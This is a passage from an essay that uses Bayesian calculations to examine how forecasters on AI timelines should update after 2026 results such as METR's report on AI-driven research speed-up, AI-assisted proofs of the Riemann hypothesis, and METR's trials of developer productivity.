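METR's finding is direct evidence for T, and it helps show which part of A failed. As with the balcony thermometer, A combines several assumptions, including that a lab's own measures would register a large speed-up and that Google was as far along as any other lab. An index did register a large speed-up at Anthropic, so the believer can no longer say with much conviction that such measures would miss one. She can more plausibly say that the loop started at Anthropic before it did at Google. T needs only one lab to succeed, so she can accept Google's report as accurate and still lose little confidence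 in T.

People reacted very differently to the same assessment. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, called it the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years and wrote that, taken naively, it pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly because he had already concluded that AI was speeding up research. He added that anyone who had to make a major update had probably been wrong beforehand.

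### Which inputs matter for Google's report

The next table changes one of the believer's inputs at a time.

| Input changed | T, posterior | A, posterior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Prior for T is 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Prior for A is 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Prior for A is 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Likelihood if both are true is 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood if both are true is 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
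| Likelihood if T is false is 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood if T is false is 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Dividing the likelihood for T and A together by five hardly matters, because it was already low. The prior for A and the likelihood of the report if T is false matter much more.

That likelihood depends on what one counts as the result. If E is only that Google saw no significant speed-up, people with long timelines would have thought it very likely, so 0.8 is reasonable and T falls just below one half. But E also includes AI writing most of Google's production code, and in 2020, say, hardly anyone with long timelines would have predicted that for 2026. Lowering the likelihood to 0.2 to reflect this leaves T almost unchanged at 0.79. If the believer's prior of 0.8 already took the code into account, however, she would be counting the same evidence twice. She should then use the probability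 of no speed-up given that AI writes most of the code, which is higher.

### What people expected of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Mathematicians had long believed it was true, so the surprise was how soon the proof came and who found it.

In a March 2026 interview, the mathematician Terence Tao explained why people prize problems like this one. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes him as fairly sure that "a new type of mathematics has to be created", or that someone has to connect two areas for the first time. Tao later speculated that a proof with AI's help might come in 2050. He was talking about mathematics, not about when AI will transform the world, but his remark provides most of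 the auxiliary that a long-timeline argument needs.

T is now the claim that transformative AI will not arrive before 2047. A is the assumption that proving a conjecture like Riemann's requires the general ability that would be decades away if T is true: inventing concepts, seeing connections between distant fields and following a long plan. T and A together imply that AI should not have been able to prove such a conjecture in 2026. E is the run of proofs that autumn, the most famous of which is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams also lists OpenAI's solution in September of the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, and 706 further results that OpenAI released on a single day in October.

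Forecasters did not expect the proof so soon. According to Williams, a group of superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus were predicting a proof in 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. He thinks the real expectation was somewhat earlier, because many users do not update their forecasts. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that someone asked him at dinner the night before whether it would still take several more years, and he answered that one shouldn't be sure of such things anymore.

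These forecasts were distributions too. A median of 2035, with the same chance of a proof every year, implies a chance of about 7 per cent a year, so a proof in 2026 did not refute it. But if another forecaster had given 2026 a 28 per cent chance, the proof would multiply the odds on her view of AI, relative to the Metaculus view, by four. One surprising result doesn't show that a forecast was mistaken, but it lowers the odds on that forecast relative to a rival that gave the result a higher probability, and the size of the drop depends on the ratio of the two probabilities.

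### The long-timeline calculation

Suppose a member of the long-timeline camp gives T a prior of 0.8 and A a prior of 0.5, and again treats them as independent. If T and A are both true, she gives the autumn's proofs a probability of only 0.02. If T is false and A is true, general ability is coming soon and would bring the proofs with it, so she gives them 0.5. If A is false, AI can master mathematics without general ability, so she gives them 0.3 whether T is true or false.

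| Combination | Prior | Likelihood of E | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.038 |
| T true, A false | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.120 | 0.577 |
| T false, A true | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.240 |
| T false, A false | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.144 |

Her probability for T falls from 0.8 to 0.62, and her probability for A falls from 0.5 to 0.28. Her odds on long timelines drop from 4 to 1.6, slightly more than the other believer's odds fell after Google's report. She now thinks the most likely explanation is that proving theorems does not take general ability.

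The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims that human-level AI is near, reached that conclusion within two days. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof amazing but denied that it meant artificial general intelligence had arrived. His main reason was that Alpöge and Claude relied on resources that other fields, such as medicine and business, lack. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and drew on a Lean library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years building. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not generalize to much else.

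Marcus wrote that he had predicted in 2024 that verification-based methods would help mathematics more than other fields. If he expected that at the time, his prior for A was low, so the failed prediction lowers the probability of T less. With A at 0.2 instead of 0.5, the probability of T falls only from 0.8 to 0.74.

He also questioned how much of the result was Claude's, arguing that current AI could not have found the proof without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, gives some support to both sides. Alpöge chose to combine two quite different ideas that he and Claude had already seen work in a simpler setting, and he steered the work towards the right version of the full problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". He gave the example of Claude's suggestion to chain together transformations of a standard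 type, with the length of the chain growing with the square root of the quantity under study. He expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

This dispute about credit has only a small effect on the probability of T. If Alpöge's guidance makes the proof five times as likely when T and A are both true, raising its probability from 0.02 to 0.1, the probability of T ends at 0.67 instead of 0.62. Marcus's point about verification is the stronger defence, because it bears on A itself.

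Marcus also complained that the proof was inelegant. It ran to about 17 million lines, which he put at 250,000 pages, and he had not heard of any new techniques in it. But Alpöge described one of the two ideas he started from as new, and he expected mathematicians to simplify the argument massively, probably right away.

### The opposite reading of the same proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, kept A and rejected long timelines, taking the proof as more evidence for what he already believed. In a post that Mowshowitz and Williams both quote, he called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods to generalize to "anything you can definitely test", which includes making AI better at making AI.

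Yudkowsky makes a good argument that solving a problem named in advance is stronger evidence than solving one picked out afterwards. Suppose there are 20 famous open problems, and AI with a narrow talent for mathematics has an independent 5 per cent chance of solving each one this year. It has a 64 per cent chance of solving at least one, which anyone can point to afterwards, but only a 5 per cent chance of solving the one someone named beforehand. As Yudkowsky says, people could reasonably ask whether AI's earlier results came from just solving the problems that happened to suit it.

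He probably overstates what people had called it, though. Williams traces the association to the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. The story is about the danger of giving a very powerful AI an innocent goal, and it doesn't imply that only such an AI could find the proof.

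The calculation shows how Marcus and Yudkowsky could draw different lessons about A. Someone who starts with a prior of only 0.2 for long timelines, and accepts the other figures in the table above, ends with T at 0.09 but with A up from 0.5 to 0.57. He already thought general ability was close, and the proofs are more likely if it is close and they require it than if mathematics is a special case. The long-timeline believer's A has fallen from 0.5 to 0.28. Both are now less confident in long timelines, but they have come to disagree about whether mathematics takes general ability. Williams leaves the question open, and points out that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

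They could narrow this disagreement by testing A separately. For example, they could check whether the models that improved most at proofs improved as much at tasks with no proof checker. Both sides would have to agree that those tasks require general ability, which may be the main difficulty.

### Which inputs matter for the proofs

| Input changed | T, posterior | A, posterior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.28 |
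| Prior for T is 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Prior for A is 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Prior for A is 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Likelihood if both are true is 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Likelihood if T is false and A is true is 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Likelihood if A is false is 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The prior for A again makes a large difference. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that such proofs require general ability should now think long timelines are probably wrong.

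The last row may be the most uncomfortable for the long-timeline camp. To blame A, one has to suppose that the proofs were reasonably likely if mathematics is a special case. The original figure for this likelihood was 0.3, but people with long timelines may not have given so high a number before November. Someone who would have said 0.1 cannot put much of the blame on A, because she did not expect AI to produce the proofs even if mathematics is a special case. Her probability for T falls to 0.44, and her probability for A rises slightly.

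Short-timeline forecasters were also surprised, which helps the long-timeline camp, because a result that surprises both camps about equally is weak evidence about which is right. If short-timeline forecasters would also have given the proofs a probability of only 0.1, the probability of long timelines falls only to 0.76. If the likelihood is 0.1 for every combination except the first, the probability of T ends at 0.71.

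### Both results on one distribution

Most people aren't firmly in either camp. Suppose someone spreads her confidence over four periods, as in the second column below. For Google's report, she uses likelihoods of 0.19, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, from the earliest period to the latest. For the proofs, she uses 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.16. The first and last figures in each set are the ones the two believers used, averaged over whether A is true, and the middle two are guesses. She also assumes that, once the period is fixed, neither result makes the other more or less likely.

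| Arrival of transformative AI | Before | After Google's report | After both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2032–2036 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 2037–2046 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| After 2046, or never | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Median year | 2036 | 2039 | 2035 |

Google's report makes her median estimate three years later, and the proofs then make it four years earlier. She keeps substantial confidence in each period throughout. The two results nearly cancel for short timelines, whose probability falls from 0.25 to 0.15 and then rises to 0.24, but she ends up with less confidence in very late arrival and more in the early 2030s. Someone who had followed only one of the two results would have changed their estimate more.

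Other distributions moved much more abruptly that month. Mowshowitz quotes an observation that prediction markets raised the chance of someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 from 5 per cent to more than 50 within about a week. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The rise multiplied the odds by at least 19, whereas in the calculation above the proofs multiplied the odds against long timelines by 2.5. A larger factor is reasonable for a question much closer to the Riemann hypothesis, but Mowshowitz still thought the market had overreacted and that its prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low to make sense.

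## Whether timeline camps meet the conditions for discounting a result

On Dorling's account, a scientist can discount a failed prediction if her theory was much more likely true than false beforehand and no plausible rival could readily explain the failure. Members of a timeline camp can often meet the first condition but seldom the second.

Whether timeline camps meet the first condition depends on the date in T. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all desk work better than most professionals at an affordable cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 25 per cent chance that, if they did agree by then, they would do so by 2039. Multiplying these gives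 a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, so "no AGI before 2040" has a probability of about 0.8, well above one half.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, is one of the best-known forecasters with short timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he gave a 50 per cent chance that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. That claim doesn't meet Dorling's condition. Kokotajlo could meet it by choosing a later date, but a claim about 2035 implies less about what AI should be doing in 2026, so a disappointing result would be weaker evidence against it.

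The second condition usually fails because people tend to call a result awkward for one camp when the other camp expected it. The table compares the lunar case with the two AI results, using the earlier illustrative figures. A small *r* means T's rivals can hardly explain the result.

| Failed prediction | *r* | Odds on A | *r* × O(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon's acceleration | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
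| No speed-up at Google | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The autumn's proofs | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |

A refutation divides the odds on T by 1 + *r* × O(A). The astronomer therefore had to divide her odds by 1.03. The two believers would have had to divide theirs by about 2.5 and 2.7 if the results had been impossible on their views, but the results were just unlikely. The believers also cannot dismiss a series of such results one at a time, because all of them were likely on the same rival view.

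### Results that neither camp expected

The case for discounting a result is strongest when the result surprised both camps. Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, has since scored his own forecasts and other people's. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

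Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. The researchers' forecast, if read as a constant chance per year, also implies about 7 per cent by then. So although Todd expected AGI much sooner than most people did, he would have been no less surprised than the median researcher. The result therefore hardly favours his view over the researchers', and someone with long timelines can reasonably keep most of her confidence in them.

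But a result that surprises both camps still favours whichever was less surprised, and some people expected the progress in mathematics. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025. Views like Schmidt's gained a lot of probability, even though only a small part of the short-timeline camp held them.

A result can also fit both camps' views equally well. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the best-known advocates of the view that AI will change society slowly, discuss an example from May 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson had concluded that AI was so far behaving like earlier general-purpose technologies, because economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. This fits their view, but Todd, who is in the short-timeline camp, also expected no large effects on growth or jobs by now. The calm economy therefore gives the long-timeline camp little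 support, and the short-timeline camp has no failed prediction to explain.

If the other camp expected the result, a believer can discount it only by doubting the auxiliary. She can check whether her doubts are reasonable by asking when she first had them, whether she also applies them to results that favor her view, and whether anyone has tested the auxiliary separately.

### Doubts from before the result

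P(A) is a prior, so only doubts that someone had before seeing the result can lower it. Eli Lifland, another member of the AI Futures Project, recorded his in advance. The project's first model predicted an AI that could outperform the best human programmers by December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he suspected that the model had flaws nobody had found. In August 2026, when progress had been slower than the project's published scenario, he wrote in the AI Futures Project's update that 2030 looked more accurate. He could blame the model without inventing an excuse. (By November he expected AI to replace human researchers in 2027, so even the model's date now looked too late.)

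Gary Marcus's record is more mixed. His 2024 prediction about verification suggests that he doubted then that great proofs require general ability. But according to Todd, he called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", though he may have been objecting to its date or some other part. If he thought such proofs were unlikely even with verification, they count more against long timelines, despite his early doubts. With a prior of 0.2 for A, the autumn's proofs lowered the long-timeline believer's probability for long timelines from 0.8 to 0.74. If she had given the proofs a probability of only 0.1 when A is false, instead of 0.3, her probability for long timelines would have fallen to 0.65.

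### The same discount for good news

Someone who doubts a test when it goes against her should also doubt it when it goes her way. The probability calculus makes this exact, because a person's prior must equal the average of her possible posteriors, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is:

P(T) = P(E) × P(T | E) + P(not-E) × P(T | not-E)

Suppose her prior for T is 0.6 and she thinks a test is equally likely to go well or badly. If a good result would raise T to 0.75, a bad one must lower it to 0.45. If she plans to stay at 0.6 after a bad result, she must also stay there after a good one.

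Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor followed this rule when many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned readers that if the disappointment had nudged them towards the "normal technology" view, they might have misunderstood that view. It is mainly about how slowly people and organizations adopt technology, so how impressive a new model is provides only weak evidence for or against it.

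Kokotajlo estimated that AI was speeding up programmers at the leading companies by a factor of 2. A METR experiment had suggested a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, and an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. According to the AI Futures Project, he treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because METR thought its figure was biased downwards, and he thought the employees were probably exaggerating. His estimate is about twice METR's 1.04 and half the survey's 4, so he corrected the two sources about equally, though he may not have worked it out this way.

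The rule also applies to professional AI evaluators. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, replied that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that Google had not defined what counted as human help, and that nobody had checked whether the agents copied existing code. But they accepted that the project added to the evidence that agents can work alone for long periods.

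In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan reported a result that suited their own view (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They had asked AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. A sceptic can ask questions similar to those they asked Google, such as how many attempts the agents had and whether better software around the models would have helped. They plan to repeat the test with improved models and software, which should answer some of these questions.

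### METR's trial of programmers

A separate test of the auxiliary is the most useful check, because people in both camps can accept its result. The early evidence that AI made programmers faster came largely from programmers' own impressions, so it relied on the auxiliary assumption that people can tell how much AI helps them. METR tested that assumption in a trial from February to June 2025.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they usually used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

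| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 24 per cent less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20 per cent less |
| Measured effect | 19 per cent more |

The 95 per cent interval for the measured effect was 2 to 39 per cent more time. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time, so they were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

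A short-timeline believer could accept the measurement but deny that it showed much about AI in general. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might have caused the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards and the developers' limited experience with the tools. Any of these could be the false auxiliary. METR (2025) encouraged some of this caution, saying that the trial supported "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more strongly than "AI slows down developers".

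METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion time by 18 per cent for the original developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. The intervals ran from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the original developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones, so both included zero.

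These results are weak evidence against the explanation that large, mature projects were the main cause of the slowdown. The new developers worked on a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. If that explanation were right, they should have benefited more than the original developers, but the estimate for them was lower. The original developers' improvement fits better with the explanation that the early tools were weak or that people had not yet learned to use them. However, the intervals overlap, and METR did not design the experiment to separate these explanations.

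The second experiment also had a new problem, which was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. It concluded that its figures were probably a lower bound on the speed-up, and only very weak evidence for how much the speed-up had grown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tried to allow for the missing people and tasks, and reached a speed-up of about 20 per cent using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure.

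So the 2025 slowdown shows little about AI in 2026, because it was measured with early-2025 tools. The developers in that trial also overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, which still matters because several later estimates rely on people's impressions. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people said that AI had made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026 and 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, which was in the middle of the trial that measured a slowdown. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, but METR also saw reasons to doubt the size of the answers. Its own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest ones. If the people in the survey exaggerated as much as the trial's developers did, their reported 2 would really be about 1.3.

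### How the authors of AI 2027 changed their forecasts

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note that November explaining that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing *AI 2027*.

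Since then they have moved in both directions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had, largely because the project now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

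The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. All the authors now expected AI that could replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They called METR's report the biggest reason.

This revision is unusually easy to study because Lifland and colleagues had published a probability beforehand. They calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. They then kept only the model's simulated futures with a speed-up of about 1.7. In half of these, AI could replace researchers by February 2027. Bayes' theorem requires discarding the futures that conflict with the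 evidence, provided that the evidence is accurate and the model is sound.

The low probability gives a reason to doubt both. Suppose a forecaster really believed the 4 per cent figure, and thought METR would report a speed-up this large 80 per cent of the time if it was real and 10 per cent of the time if it was not. After the report, she should give the speed-up a probability of only 0.25. To reach 0.8, she would have to put the chance of METR reporting such a speed-up by mistake below 1 in 100. METR said it would not be surprised if overall progress was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, and by the authors' method the lower figure implies an AI speed-up of only about 1.24.

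The authors moved much further than this forecaster would. They may have trusted METR more than she does, or had less confidence in their own model than its 4 per cent suggests. They also had other evidence, including trends in how much of its research Anthropic had automated. They looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusion. In August they had admitted that their existing views might have subconsciously biased their choice of the model's inputs. METR's report favoured short timelines, so the same bias may also have made them readier to accept it.

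### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is harder to score because it describes how AI will affect society and gives no date. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (April 2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter of the same name that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology.

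By July 2026 their position had become more conditional. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a conference of AI researchers that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He also said that he was not very worried about the possibility, and that nothing a company achieved in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and planned to test claims about self-improvement directly. They still thought the main limit on how fast AI transforms society would be how fast people and organizations change.

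They seem to have become less sure that self-improvement would leave their framework intact, while keeping the main claim. That claim was in the essay from the start, so they did not invent it to explain away the results of 2026. But they published no probabilities, so nobody can work out whether they changed their minds by the right amount. Their view would be easier to test if they said how much AI would have to change growth or employment, and by when, for them to give it up.

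### Forecasters who tried to change each other's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 who disagreed about whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad). It reports that the concerned group put the probability at 20 per cent and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent, so the concerned group's odds were about 200 times the sceptics'. After discussing their reasons at length, neither group moved much towards the other.

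The study was about risk rather than timelines, but it examined likelihoods as few other studies have. Participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best they found was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two groups. Both groups had therefore said in advance that most results from the next few years would hardly change their views. That gives them some grounds for discounting an unfavourable result, but it also means neither group can treat a favourable one as vindication.

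Over a longer period, the institute asked the same members of its expert panel, in summer 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264 people who answered both times, 74 per cent stayed within one level of their first answer, 15 per cent moved up by more than one level and 11 per cent moved down by more than one.

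These are small changes for a period in which AI often beat the panel's forecasts. Todd, a panel member, had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. AI had already reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025. In the spring survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 80 per cent of software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model could do tasks of 3.1 hours.

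The panelists may have been reluctant to change their minds, or they may have thought that test scores are weak evidence about AI's importance in 2040. The averages are consistent with both. To distinguish the two explanations, the institute would have to ask people, before a result is known, how likely that result is if AI becomes a technology of the century and how likely it is if AI does not.
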